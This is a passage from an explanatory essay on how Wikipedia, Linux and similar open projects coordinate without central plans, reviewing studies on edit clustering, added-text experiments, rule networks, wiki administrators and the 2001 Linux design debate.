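For major edits, this conclusion depends on comparing a doubling of undiscussed edits with a doubling of discussed ones. The average article received 146 undiscussed major edits a year but only 39 in sessions that included talk, so doubling the undiscussed edits means adding almost four times as many. Per edit, discussed major edits were associated with a larger improvement. The likely ranges of the two estimates also overlap widely. The study supports the value of undiscussed work, especially small corrections, but it does not show that major changes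 go better without talk.

### When talk stops helping

Kittur and Kraut's 2008 study *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds in Wikipedia* examined when an article benefits from having more editors. It measured quality more than once and accounted for earlier quality. According to a summary by Kittur, Lee and Kraut in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence*, discussion improved articles with relatively few editors but harmed those with many. Large groups did better when a small core did most of the editing. Kittur and Kraut regarded concentrating the work this way as implicit coordination, since a few people can share a mental picture of the article more easily than hundreds can.

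The 2008 study also found that discussion was particularly useful early in an article's life, the stage when Rezgui, Crowston and Jullien saw the least of it. These findings are compatible because early discussion could be both rare and valuable.

Kittur and Kraut had measured only an article's overall quality, so they could not tell which kinds of work suffered when many people took part. Kittur, Lee and Kraut studied this in 20 articles on American rock singers. Articles with more editors had more words, links, references and images, but tended to be slightly less readable.

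Their second study used reviews of 230 articles, in which other Wikipedians had suggested 4,601 improvements. The researchers separated problems that one person could fix fairly independently, such as a missing fact or source, from problems that depended on other parts of the article, such as badly ordered sections, bias, inconsistent formatting and prose that did not flow. Articles with more editors had a larger share of these interdependent problems if the editing was spread evenly, but the share stayed about the same regardless of the number of editors if a small core did most of the editing.

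Editors were not randomly assigned to these articles, so other differences between the articles may explain some of the pattern. Still, the pattern is consistent with what editors can learn from the page itself. Someone new to an article can usually see how to fix a typo, a blanked section or a missing date without asking anyone. But the order of the sections and the balance between viewpoints depend on choices that the text may not explain, and a few editors can settle those on the talk page. When an article has hundreds of editors, the evidence favours having a small group do most of the writing while the rest add facts and make corrections.

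## Does one edit cause the next?

Counting undiscussed edits cannot show whether one edit prompted the next. Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Stigmergy in Open Collaboration*, tried to address this by dividing stigmergy into two processes. In collective modification, many people can change the same object and build on each other's changes. In collective excitation, one person's change stimulates further changes. Every wiki article allows collective modification, but ten people could edit an article years apart, each for reasons unrelated to the earlier edits, without any collective excitation.

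### Thirty-four hours on the "Myst" article

Zheng and colleagues' main example comes from the Wikipedia article on the computer game *Myst*. An anonymous editor added a sentence saying that the game had come out for the iPhone and iPod Touch on "the 2nd of May, 2009", as a 700 MB download. The sentence overlapped with text already in the article and had no source. The file was slightly larger than 700 MB, and the date was in the wrong format and seemed to be incorrect. Over the next 34 hours, four other editors worked on these problems.

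Some repairs created new problems. An anonymous editor gave April 22 as the release date, so the article now had two release dates. Another editor, Islander, found that both were valid, because the developer had released the game on April 22 and Apple's store had offered it from May 2. Islander explained this in the article but could not find a suitable source, and left a "citation needed" tag.

A newcomer without an account had meanwhile added a link to a YouTube video, which was the wrong kind of source in the wrong format. Within 30 minutes David Fuchs, one of the article's leading contributors, fixed this with a correctly formatted link to the game's official website. Less than 40 minutes later the newcomer came back, polished Fuchs's text and added another source, this time in the right format. Zheng and colleagues think that Fuchs's edit both taught and encouraged the newcomer.

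At least some of these edits must have been reactions to an earlier one, since an editor can only correct the date format in a sentence that already exists. However, the researchers picked the example from a dense cluster of edits, so it cannot show how often this happens. The editors were also mostly fixing faults in the new sentence, so a sentence without faults might not have prompted any edits.

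### Measuring clusters

If edits stimulate more edits, they should cluster, with several changes to the same part of an article within a short time. Zheng and colleagues measured this with Moran's I, a statistic that shows whether neighbouring places tend to have similar values:

I = (N / W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the number of edits in unit i, x̄ is the average over all N units, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. W is the sum of all the wᵢⱼ.

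Suppose four units in a row have 4, 4, 0 and 0 edits. The average is 2, so the units differ from it by +2, +2, −2 and −2. Multiplying the differences for each pair of neighbours gives 4, −4 and 4, which sum to 4. The formula counts every pair in both directions, so the double sum is 8 and W is 6. The squared differences sum to 16, so Moran's I is (4/6) × (8/16), or about 0.33. If the same eight edits alternate as 4, 0, 4, 0, all three products are −4, the double sum is −24, and the result is (4/6) × (−24/16) = −1. Edits scattered at random over a large grid give a value close to 0.

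For a real article, Zheng and colleagues drew a grid with one column for each day since the article's creation and ten rows, each covering 10% of its length. They used percentages because articles grow, so word 500 may be near the end of an article one year and near the beginning a few years later. But a large addition at the end also shifts the relative position of everything before it.

Two articles with almost the same number of edits can have very different Moran's I values. "Macintosh Classic" had 376 edits and scored 0.39, whereas "Photo Booth" had 377 and scored 0.048. "Myst" scored 0.213.

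The researchers calculated the statistic for 2,275 articles related to the company Apple, leaving out bots and any article with fewer than 30 edits. The mean was 0.107, and more than 98% of the articles scored above zero. They then compared articles, controlling for age, page views, number of editors, share of unregistered editors, share of reverts and topic.

An article whose Moran's I was one standard deviation (0.1) higher had 16.1% more editing time per editor, or a little over two minutes. It also had 1.68 times the odds of a higher quality grade. For example, an article with a 20% chance of reaching a certain grade would have about a 30% chance if its odds were 1.68 times as high.

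### Clusters without reactions

News can also produce clusters. When Apple announces a phone, dozens of people may update the same paragraph that day, whether or not anyone else has edited it. To check this, Zheng and colleagues repeated the analysis on 671 articles about ancient philosophy, which is seldom in the news. The association with editing time was stronger there (a coefficient of 0.255, against 0.161 for the Apple articles), and the association with quality was about the same. News is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

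It is harder to rule out that one busy person caused the clustering. For example, a hypothetical article is 1,000 days old and has 30 edits, 20 of them scattered far apart. One person made the other ten in a single evening, working from the introduction to the last section and saving once in each tenth of the article. If squares that share a side count as neighbours, this article's Moran's I is about 0.16, which is well above the Apple average even though no editor reacted to another.

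The same evening would also increase the measured editing time. Zheng and colleagues grouped each person's saves into sessions, which ended when an hour passed without another save, and added up their lengths. Three hours of writing would therefore count as a long session if the editor saved ten times, but the time couldn't be measured if the editor saved only once. A person who spends an evening on an article also probably improves it, so one diligent editor could produce the clustering, the long session and the better grade.

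The article's checks do not settle this. Zheng and colleagues tried ending sessions after 30 minutes or three hours instead of one, but neither change breaks up a burst of saves. They also followed 844 articles from year to year and found more editing time and larger quality gains in years with more clustering. This comparison rules out lasting differences between articles, such as topic popularity, as the explanation, but not a devoted editor who was active in one year and gone the next. To test for that, they could have merged each person's consecutive saves before calculating Moran's I, or counted only neighbouring edits by different people.

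Zheng and colleagues also examined the effect of email notifications, which English Wikipedia introduced in April 2012 to tell editors about changes to pages on their watchlists. If editors react to each other, faster news of changes should strengthen the effect, and the associations with editing time and quality were stronger from 2012 onwards. But this only compares the years before and after the change, so anything else that changed on Wikipedia around then could have contributed. They accept that they have shown an association, and that Moran's I captures a pattern consistent with stigmergy but doesn't show what editors had read before they acted.

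### Do longer articles attract more editors?

In *Cumulative Growth in User-Generated Content Production*, Aaltonen and Seiler (2015) counted one person's repeated saves of an article as a single edit if they fell within eight hours and nobody else edited the article in between. For most of their analysis they counted how many different people edited an article each week. They removed bots, reverts and obvious vandalism, and chose 1,310 articles about the Roman Empire, partly because little new information on the subject was likely to appear between 2002 and 2009.

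Aaltonen and Seiler asked whether an article gets more editors once it is longer. They compared each article with its own average, because popular topics have both long articles and many editors, so a comparison between articles would prove little. They also allowed for Wikipedia's overall growth from week to week. An additional 10,000 characters went with 0.204 more editors a week, or about one more every five weeks. This is a considerable effect for articles that averaged 0.22 editors a week, but 10,000 characters is more than twice the length of the median article in the group, which had about 4,200 in 2009.

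Rising interest in a topic could also bring an article both more text and more editors. Aaltonen and Seiler tested for this in several ways. Giving every article its own growth trend reduced the estimate to 0.130. Comparing the number of editors in the week before and the week after sudden jumps of more than 1,000 characters gave 0.219.

The most convincing check used deleted text. If rising interest were the real cause, all past edits, including those that added text later removed, should help predict how many people edit an article now. But once the researchers accounted for the article's current length, the total amount of past editing added almost nothing to the prediction, so editors seemed to be responding to the text still on the page.

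Nobody assigned the extra text at random, so these checks cannot exclude every other cause. The weekly count can also include the person who wrote the addition. For example, someone who adds a long section on Roman aqueducts on Sunday and corrects it on Wednesday may count as an editor attracted by the longer article.

To estimate the long-term effect, Aaltonen and Seiler simulated 10,000 articles in which longer text attracted more editors, who then added more text. When they reran the simulation without this feedback, the articles were on average 45% shorter after eight years. They call the simulation a back-of-the-envelope exercise. Its result depends on added text continuing to attract editors for as long as it stays in the article.

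### Adding text at random

In *Externalities in Knowledge Production* (2021), Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues ran the experiment that Aaltonen and Seiler could only approximate. They randomly chose half of the 240 articles on 60 medium-sized Spanish cities in the French, German, Italian and Dutch editions of Wikipedia. In August 2014 they added about 2,000 characters of text and some photographs to each chosen article, mostly by translating material from the Spanish and English editions. They left the other articles alone and followed both groups for four years.

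In the Dutch part of the experiment, a single editor deleted all 30 additions within 24 hours. Hinnosaar and colleagues therefore based their main results on the 180 French, German and Italian pages, where the new text survived well. Including the Dutch pages did not change their conclusions.

In each of the first two years, the pages with added text had about 0.11 more editors a month than they otherwise would have. The average for all the pages over the whole period was about 0.33 a month, so the relative increase was large, but it amounted to only one additional editor per page every nine months. In the third and fourth years, the estimated effect was close to zero.

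Hinnosaar and colleagues then looked at what the additional editors had changed. When they excluded edits to the two paragraphs they had added, the first-year increase almost disappeared, dropping from 0.118 edits a month to 0.006. The second-year increase fell by about half, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from chance. So most of the new activity went into editing text that somebody had just written, as with the *Myst* sentence.

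If Wikipedia articles grew like the termites' pillars, the pages with added text should have grown faster than the others. After four years, they were still longer by roughly the 2,000 characters the researchers had added. The estimated effect on growth, excluding that text, was about 3%, with a likely range from −7% to +12%.

Quality showed the same pattern. Raters who knew the language scored each page against the English article on the same city, which was set at 100. The additions raised the typical page's completeness score from about 72 to 98. Over the next four years the two groups improved by similar amounts, and Hinnosaar and colleagues could rule out an additional gain in overall quality of more than four points.

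With only 180 pages, the experiment could easily have missed a modest long-term effect. The results are consistent with either additional growth of 5% or a loss of 5%. The short-term effect is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers tested many outcomes, which raises the odds that one looks significant by chance, and the increase in editing was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for this. They suggest that a cautious reader treat the increase as tentative.

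A single editor can also distort an average based on so few pages. Hinnosaar and colleagues (2020) report in an earlier draft of the paper that one editor expanded the French article on Cordoba from 19,426 to 100,702 characters in August 2016. This alone raised the average length of the 90 pages with added text by about 900 characters. The two paragraphs from 2014 may have inspired this editor, but it is at least as likely that the editor just loved Cordoba. The researchers' conclusions do not depend on this page.

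### Readers follow links, but do editors?

An edit might also affect other articles. A better article on a Roman general may draw more readers, some of whom click through to the article on a battle and notice a mistake there. Zhu, Walker and Muchnik (2020), in *Content Growth and Attention Contagion in Information Networks*, studied this with a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes the place of random assignment. The event was a programme that motivated students to write for Wikipedia. The researchers compared the articles the students had expanded with matched articles.

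The median addition was 3,180 characters and attracted about two more editors over six months, according to the summary by Hinnosaar and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also found that attention, measured by page views, spread to the articles that the expanded ones linked to. Zhu explains in the dissertation *Bias, inequality, and polarization in modern digital information systems* (2021) that readers reach an article both from outside Wikipedia, such as from a search engine, and from other Wikipedia articles. An article with few incoming links may therefore remain neglected even if it is good.

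Zhu and colleagues then drew on their estimates to simulate ways of using this spread to help neglected topics. In the simulation, additions that took advantage of it could as much as double the total attention flowing to a cluster of neglected articles. They did not test this approach on Wikipedia itself.

More readers do not necessarily lead to more editing. Aaltonen and Seiler mention earlier work by Michael Kummer, who found that a surge of readers on one article increased the readership of related articles but had very little effect on how much people edited them. Their own data are consistent with this, since about 85% of the people who edited the Roman Empire articles worked on only one of them. There is therefore much better evidence that readers follow links between articles than that editors do.

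### Why the estimates differ

Hinnosaar and colleagues converted the three estimates to a common scale, the number of additional editors a month for every 2,000 characters of added text.

| Study | Who added the text | Period measured | Additional editors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaltonen and Seiler | Ordinary editors | Following week | 0.18 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Students | Six months | 0.21 |
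| Hinnosaar and colleagues | Researchers | Years 1 and 2 | 0.11 |
| Hinnosaar and colleagues | Researchers | Years 3 and 4 | About 0.01 |

The short-term estimates are closer than they look, because the experiment's likely range for the first year, about 0.03 to 0.20, includes Aaltonen and Seiler's figure. Some of the remaining gap may come from timing. If people who watch a page check new text soon after it appears, measured activity per month will be higher over the first week or the first six months than when averaged over a year.

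The simulation and the experiment disagree about how long the effect lasts. In Aaltonen and Seiler's simulation, text attracted editors for as long as it stayed on the page, but in the experiment the attraction was gone by the third year. The simulation also switched off feedback from everything an article had ever contained, starting with its first sentence, while the experiment tested a single addition to existing pages. Even with strong feedback, the experiment would therefore have shown a difference smaller than 45%.

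The pages were also at different stages of development. Many of the Roman Empire articles were new, and Wikipedia was still growing quickly for most of the period. The city pages were older and covered the basics, though they were missing a lot. A newcomer who finds a three-line article on an emperor can easily think of things to add. According to Hinnosaar and colleagues, earlier research by Gerald Kane and Sam Ransbotham found that additional text brought more contributors to undeveloped articles, and that this effect might disappear as articles became complete. In the experiment, the effect also seemed larger on the weaker pages, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

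A simple model in the 2020 draft shows how existing text can either speed up or slow down later growth. Editors arrive one at a time, look at the page and decide how much to add:

x = (α + β) / γ + μ(X), or nothing if this is negative

In this formula, x is the editor's contribution, X is the amount already on the page, α is the editor's interest in having a good article, β is the pleasure of contributing, and γ reflects how quickly the work becomes tiring. The last term, μ(X), is how much the existing text helps or hinders the next contribution.

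Suppose two pages are identical except that one has received 2,000 additional characters. If μ is always zero, each editor adds the same amount to either page, and the gap stays at 2,000. If μ is 0.01 times X, the next editor adds 20 more characters to the longer page than to the shorter one, and the gap grows to 2,020, then to about 2,040. If μ is −0.01 times X, the gap shrinks in the same way. In the experiment, the gap hardly changed.

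Hinnosaar and colleagues give reasons why an edit might encourage or discourage later ones. New text may alert the people who watch a page, move the page up in search results or give readers ideas. It may also use up the easiest contributions, suggest that somebody is already looking after the page, or make the article harder to reorganise. They expect the encouraging effects to dominate on young pages and the discouraging ones on nearly complete pages. The steady gap could therefore mean that there was no feedback, or that the two effects roughly cancelled out on these half-finished articles.

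On at least one other project, the discouraging effects seem to have outweighed the encouraging ones. OpenStreetMap is a map of the world that volunteers draw and correct, and it started with better data in some regions than in others. In a 2019 study that Hinnosaar and colleagues discuss, Abhishek Nagaraj found that ten years later, the maps of regions that started with better data were about 10% worse. Nagaraj's explanation is that people look after the streets and bridges they have drawn themselves, and the better starting data left them less to draw. Hinnosaar and colleagues expect this effect to be weaker on Wikipedia because an article does not display who wrote which sentence.

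## Where does direction come from when nobody holds the whole plan?

One edit can prompt the next without anybody deciding what the encyclopedia should become. Wikipedia and Linux still have a direction, in the sense that the encyclopedia, the code and the rules around them change in some ways much more than in others. Nobody has to intend this direction, which depends on which tasks contributors pick, which rules they inherit, who can refuse their changes, and which of several competing versions people use.

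### Contributors pick their own tasks

In *Coase's Penguin, or Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, Benkler (2002) saw an advantage in letting people choose their own work, because they usually know better than a manager what they are good at. The drawback is that the artifact is shaped by whatever the contributors happen to know and need. For example, BibDesk got its combined column for journals and conferences because one volunteer had a small laptop.

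In *Misalignment Between Supply and Demand of Quality Content in Peer Production Communities*, Warncke-Wang, Ranjan and colleagues (2015) compared the quality of Wikipedia articles with their readership. If editors worked on what readers wanted, the most-read articles would also be the best. The researchers found an extensive mismatch between quality and readership in all four language editions they studied.

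Wikipedia's best-known skew is in its biographies. Tripodi (2021) reported in *Ms. Categorized* that fewer than 19% of the more than 1.5 million biographies on English Wikipedia were about women, and by 2025 the share had risen to only about 20%. In a 2010 survey cited in *Templates and sovereignty* (Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues, 2026), 87% of editors were men.

Self-selection can't explain the whole gap. Historians and newspapers have written far more about men, and Wikipedia's rules require published sources, so even a balanced group of editors would probably produce more biographies of men. Editors also apply the rules unevenly. Tripodi found that they were more likely to nominate women's biographies for deletion, even when the subject met Wikipedia's criteria.

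### The first rules stay on top

Wikipedia's rules are wiki pages that link to each other. Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016), in *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, used these links to find out which rules matter most on English Wikipedia and how long they have mattered. They started from the page "Assume good faith" and followed its links to other pages about how editors ought to behave, then did the same from those pages. After removing lists, noticeboards and outreach projects, they had 1,976 pages with 17,235 links between them. Only 169 were official policies or guidelines. Most of the others were essays, in which editors give advice or opinions that nobody has to follow.

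To rank the pages, the researchers imagined a reader who clicks on links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page. A page's centrality is the probability of finding this reader there. In its standard form, the calculation is

cᵢ = ε / N + (1 − ε) × Σⱼ cⱼ / kⱼ

Here cᵢ is the centrality of page i, N is the number of pages, and ε is the chance of a random jump, which Heaberlin and DeDeo set at 0.15. The sum covers every page j that links to page i, and kⱼ is the number of links on page j. Suppose a page with a centrality of 0.02 has ten links. Each link adds 0.85 × 0.02 / 10 = 0.0017 to the centrality of the page it leads to. The average page has a total centrality of only about 0.0005, so one link from a prominent rule can add more than three times that amount.

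The three most central pages in 2015 were instructions to write from a neutral point of view, include only verifiable information, and use reliable sources. All of the top twenty existed by the end of 2006. Eleven dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3% as many active editors as at its peak in March 2007. For pages that already existed in 2001, centrality in that year correlated at 0.87 with centrality in 2015.

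Part of the reason is that pages with more links gain new ones faster. A page with fewer than 100 incoming links gained about 12.7% more links each year on average, and the rate was slightly lower for pages with fewer than ten. A rule with 80 incoming links would therefore gain about ten in a year, while a new one with eight would gain about one. The new rule never catches up at these rates, even if it is just as sensible. But many pages from the early years remained as obscure as much younger ones, and the number of people who had edited a page predicted its centrality far better than its age did.

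Heaberlin and DeDeo suggest several reasons why there were no revolutions. The first editors may have written good rules. People who liked the rules may have been more likely to join, and people who disliked them may have found it easier to reinterpret a famous page than to replace it. Or the early rules may suit the people who wrote them. If the founders were mostly students with flexible hours, for example, they might have written rules that favour whoever can answer criticism quickly, which puts later editors who have jobs with fixed hours at a disadvantage.

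The study probably makes the rules look somewhat more stable than they were, because it omits any rule whose page had been deleted by August 2015. A page can also keep its rank while its content changes, as happened with the neutrality rule. The set of topics that editors consider fundamental did persist. This still matters because an editor in a dispute in 2015 had to argue in terms of neutrality and verifiability, even if the meanings of those words had changed.

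As the network grew, the leading rules also became more separate. Fewer pages depended on several of them at once, and the pages around each rule became more similar in subject. Editors rarely wrote pages to reconcile two rules, though one essay, "Civil POV pushing", describes people who stay polite while they slant an article. Heaberlin and DeDeo compare this separation to older bureaucracies. According to a 1977 theory by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, organisations adopt grand principles partly to look legitimate, and keep them separate so that nobody has to face the contradictions between them.

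### Five Wikipedias with similar histories

English Wikipedia might be a special case, so Hwang and Shaw (2022), in *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias*, compared 780 rule pages from the English, German, French, Japanese and Spanish editions. Each edition's editors largely govern themselves. Depending on the edition, roughly 50–80% of the rules date from its first five years, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Replication data release for examining how rules and rule-making across Wikipedias evolve*. In all five editions, rule changes later became rarer and smaller, and editors increasingly discussed the rules instead of rewriting them.

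The five histories are not independent evidence, because some editions copied rules from other editions. Japanese editors created 29 rule pages in their first year of rule-making, and at least 16 of these started as translations of English pages. The Japanese edition therefore got its direction partly from a few hundred or a few thousand people who had been arguing in English two years earlier.

Each edition also developed rules of its own. By the end of 2020, 221 of the pages had counterparts in all five editions, but 259 had no counterpart in the other four. Editors paid much more attention to the shared rules. The typical shared rule had 31,806 links from other pages, compared with 449 for a rule found in only one edition. Some local rules may have counterparts that nobody had linked yet, so the true overlap could be larger.

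### How a banner becomes consensus

A page of advice becomes an official rule when somebody adds a template, a short piece of reusable code that displays a banner at the top saying so. Under English Wikipedia's policy on policies, rules should reflect the consensus of the community. To find out who had given rules their status, Jankowski and colleagues chose 15 prominent rules from the Arabic, Dutch, English, French and Spanish editions, collected 8,040 edits, and looked for every point at which somebody set or challenged a rule's official status.

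Ten of the 15 rules went through just 35 such steps in total, made by 32 users. Typically one person wrote the page, and then one or two others added or changed a banner without any vote or visible debate. About half of the rules reached their final status within a year of the first edit, often well before editors had worked out what the rule should say.

The other cases drew more participation. Spanish editors voted on two rules, with about 70 voters on one and 38 on the other. The English guideline on reliable sources changed status nine times in two days while 40 people argued about it on the talk page. Months later Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, changed the banner himself, which annoyed some editors, and the dispute ended soon afterwards. Even these groups were tiny for a site with hundreds of thousands of accounts.

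Jankowski and colleagues conclude that a handful of people determined the consensus rather than just recording it, which goes a bit further than their evidence. On a wiki, anyone who objects to a new banner can usually remove it, so one that survives for fifteen years has at least some acceptance. But only people watching the page at the time could have objected easily. Later editors saw an official rule, often on a page that newcomers could not edit, with a notice to obtain consensus before changing it, though the original author had needed no such consensus.

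An easy improvement might be for a rule's banner to link to the vote on it and give the date, as the final banners from the Spanish votes do. A newcomer could then see how many people agreed to the rule, and when.

### Who can say no

Changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, go through several people. A programmer emails a patch to the relevant mailing list and to the maintainer of that part of the code, such as a file system or a family of network cards. Other developers criticise it, and the programmer may have to revise it several times. If the maintainer accepts the patch, they add it to their own copy of the kernel. At the start of each release cycle, Torvalds opens a "merge window" of about two weeks, in which maintainers ask him to pull in the changes they have collected. After that he accepts mainly fixes until the new version is ready.

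Only Torvalds can add changes to the official kernel, but he relies on other people's judgment for nearly all of them. According to the kernel's guide to its development process, he directly chose only 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, which came out in 2011. The maintainers below him therefore have a lot of say over their areas. A network maintainer who dislikes an approach can keep it out for years without Torvalds seeing it.

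Wikis have a flatter structure, but their administrators can delete pages, lock them and block users. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, asked whether power in wikis becomes more concentrated as they grow. The German sociologist Robert Michels had proposed an "iron law of oligarchy" for political parties a century earlier. He argued that a small group of leaders gradually monopolises authority, develops its own interests and redirects the organisation to serve them.

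Shaw and Hill used the complete records of 683 wikis hosted by Wikia, a company Wales co-founded. The wikis covered subjects such as video games, television shows and the city of Seattle. They were the largest 1% on the site, excluding some with damaged data, and the median wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators. Shaw and Hill used week-by-week data to test three predictions, allowing for each wiki's age, size and current activity.

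| As a wiki gains contributors | Estimated change when accounts grow about 2.7-fold |
|---|---|
| It is less likely to appoint a new administrator in a given week | Odds 19% lower |
| Administrators make more of the edits to pages about running the wiki | About 3% more edits by them |
| Administrators undo more edits by experienced contributors | About 5% more reverts |

The article's regression table shows that the 3% and 5% correspond to a 2.7-fold increase in the number of accounts, not the 1% increase stated in the text. The effects on what administrators do are therefore small. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that, for a typical wiki, they amount to a fraction of an edit per week.

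The result for appointments is more substantial. Seattle Wiki added no administrators after late 2005, although its number of contributors kept rising until the data ended in 2010. The researchers also found that, after adjusting for the amount of work involved in running a wiki, fewer people, administrators or not, took part in that work as the wiki grew.

It is harder to tell whether the leaders' interests diverged from everyone else's. Shaw and Hill used reverts as a sign of divergence, and counted only reverts of people who had made at least five edits that survived and had no more than a quarter of their edits undone, which excludes most vandalism. But an administrator who undoes a clumsy edit to a plot summary may have the same goals as the person who made it. The study gives good evidence that authority stays with an early group, but much weaker evidence that this group leads the wiki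 in a direction its members don't want. A few of the wikis looked considerably more democratic than the rest.

### Torvalds on luck and evolution

In late November 2001, a discussion about coding style on the Linux mailing list turned into an argument over whether the kernel had a direction. Larry McVoy, a programmer who admired the discipline of Sun Microsystems' engineers, had complained that it didn't. Rik van Riel, a kernel developer, agreed that Linux "isn't going anywhere in particular" and seemed to progress by sheer luck. Torvalds, in a post that Manolov (2001) quoted with delight, answered that this was a strength. He wrote that evolution had produced human beings without a design, and that Linux had the same ingredients: people copied each other's code freely, tried many things in parallel, and had demanding users who dropped whatever worked badly.

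In the thread *Coding style - a non-issue*, Torvalds (2001) said that Linux "wasn't designed". He acknowledged that Unix, the older system on which Linux is modelled, had provided a scaffold and a shared picture for programmers to talk about. But he compared this to knowing that a car will have four wheels and headlights, when the difficulty is in the details. He said that what Linux had become had nothing in common with what he had imagined ten years earlier. He described the changes to Linux as mutations that were "less than random", since programmers change code for a reason, and so the system improved faster than it would have by chance.

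In another post two hours later, Torvalds claimed that "there is no common goal". Each developer has some idea of where to take the system, he argued, but most work happens because one person is interested in one thing. Together, these many small, deliberate improvements move Linux in a direction that none of the developers foresaw. He thought this was safer than following a plan. A disciplined team gets from A to B with less effort, but nobody knows whether B is the right place to go, and people who walk in single file "only need to make one mistake to die". Torvalds also predicted that Sun was doomed. Oracle bought the company in 2010, but one company's fate is poor evidence for a theory of engineering, and many projects without a plan have failed too.

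In one of the unkind replies, which Phillips (2001) quoted, McVoy wrote that letting software evolve was fine, but "somebody needs to keep an eye on it". He added that if Torvalds really believed otherwise, he should resign and see what happened. Torvalds answered that he was not indispensable. He said that he directed some things, but so did the other leading developers, the companies that used Linux, and the users whose complaints showed what worked.

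Another developer, Horst von Brand, pointed out that patches went through a very harsh evaluation before they entered the official code. McVoy replied, "That evaluation is the design." He argued that if Linux really developed by mutation, Torvalds would apply every patch and then remove the bad ones. Phillips defended Torvalds by calling him "a filter, not a designer". On this view, programmers carefully engineer the small parts, as Phillips did himself, but nobody engineers the whole.

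McVoy was right that refusing patches is a form of control, but that doesn't mean the result was designed. A pigeon breeder chooses which birds reproduce rather than designing their feathers, and can choose only from the birds that hatch. Over many generations, these choices can still change the breed enormously, whether or not the breeder has a final form in mind.

An invented example shows how strongly a filter can steer a project. Suppose programmers submit 1,000 patches that help large servers and 1,000 that help laptops, and the maintainers accept 60% of the server patches and 40% of the laptop patches. Linux gets 600 server patches and 400 laptop patches. If programmers notice this and divide their next 2,000 patches in the same proportion, they submit 1,200 for servers and 800 for laptops, and the maintainers accept 720 and 320. In two rounds, an even split in submissions has become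 a ratio of more than two to one in accepted patches. This can happen without any maintainer planning a server system or even noticing the preference.

Competition between whole versions can also change the direction, as van Riel had recently seen. In September 2001 Torvalds had replaced van Riel's memory-management code in the official kernel with a rival design by Andrea Arcangeli. Alan Cox, another leading developer, kept van Riel's code in a separate version of the kernel, so users could run either one. Van Riel now said that Cox's version had become stable about four months before Torvalds's. He also said that two earlier series of the official kernel had become stable only after Cox took them over. Van Riel was not neutral and gave no measurements, but if he was right, unplanned variation needed a careful person to make it usable.

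Van Riel also doubted that selection finds the best design. In an exchange that Phillips quoted, he argued that it favours the best return for the effort. Ingo Molnar, another kernel developer, objected that effort plays no part in biological evolution. For software written by volunteers, van Riel's argument is stronger. BibDesk's developers saved effort by putting off hard features until someone could write them in a weekend. With this approach, a difficult but excellent design might never be built.

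Torvalds soon moved away from this position, writing on 17 December that sound software engineering means designing good interfaces and making the low-level code adhere to them. McVoy put this next to the earlier post and asked, "So which is it?" The two statements are compatible if an interface counts as part of the scaffold, though that involves considerably more design than "it wasn't designed" suggests. An interface fixes how two pieces of code communicate and leaves programmers free to change what happens behind it, so a few deliberate decisions can guide a lot of unplanned work.

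### Is "stigmergy" a polite word for hierarchy?

One objection is that calling these projects stigmergic might just hide an ordinary bureaucracy. Wikipedia has policies, administrators and an arbitration committee, and Linux has a chain of maintainers with one man at the top. The American feminist Jo Freeman made a similar complaint about activist groups in the early 1970s. She argued that every group has a structure and can choose only whether to make it formal. When a group denies that it has leaders, it is harder to hold them to account.

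Defenders of the term can reply that the rules are artifacts too. Somebody writes a page about how to treat sources, somebody else corrects it, and a third person cites it in an argument, which brings more editors to the page. These changes are recorded publicly. *Building Governance Capability in Online Social Production* (Aaltonen and Lanzara, 2015) describes Wikipedia's governance as a skill its contributors developed together as new problems came up. It does not depend on any particular person or group, and much of it is built into everyday editing rather than left to a separate administration.

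This is a fair account of how many of the rules arose, but it does not answer the objection. A government ministry also runs on documents that officials amend and cite, and it is still a bureaucracy. And as Jankowski and colleagues observe, the official banner changes how people treat a rule page. Readers were welcome to improve the page like any other until it got the banner, and after that they were supposed to obey it. A rule may have been easy to edit for six months in 2005 and practically fixed for the twenty years since.

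The objection applies more to direction than to daily work. Torvalds can refuse a patch, but he can't order a volunteer to write one. A Wikipedia administrator can lock the article on Lincoln but can't make anyone research his childhood. A manager at a firm, by contrast, can both reject work and assign it. That difference has narrowed in Linux because companies now pay most of the kernel's developers and can tell them what to work on, but no single company can assign work across the whole project.

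### Does the project have a goal of its own?

Perhaps the group holds the whole plan even though no member does. DeDeo, who co-wrote the study of Wikipedia's rules, argued for something like this in *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014). Using records of cooperation and conflict among editors, DeDeo found that some effects of individual experience could still be seen in the group's behaviour, while others disappeared. DeDeo concluded that researchers can't make sense of large social groups without referring to what a group believes or values, which they would miss by describing each member separately.

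The opposing view is that only people have goals, and that "Wikipedia wants to be neutral" is shorthand for what many editors want and do. Torvalds's posts fit this view, since he saw only individuals with their own interests. A description can also be useful without being literally true. Traders say the market is nervous, and this helps them predict prices, but few think the market has feelings.

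The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a stricter test in *Group Agency* (2011). In their account, an agent represents how things are and how they should be, and can act to make the two match. Their simplest example is a small robot that looks at cylinders on a table and sets upright any that have fallen over. Wikipedia does something similar when a vandal blanks a page and an editor or a program restores it within minutes. But so does a termite colony when it repairs a hole in its nest, and such repairs don't show whether the group has views that differ from its members'.

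List and Pettit show how a group could have such views. Suppose three editors must decide whether to include a sentence in an article, and they agree that it belongs only if its source is reliable and the fact is important.

| Editor | Reliable source? | Important fact? | Include the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

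The majority accepts both reasons for including the sentence but leaves it out, even though each editor is consistent. To act consistently, the group has to adopt at least one position that most of its members reject. For example, it could vote on each reason and then include the sentence, although Ben and Carla both oppose including it. This is why List and Pettit think a well-organised group can have judgments of its own, even though it consists only of its members and their procedures.

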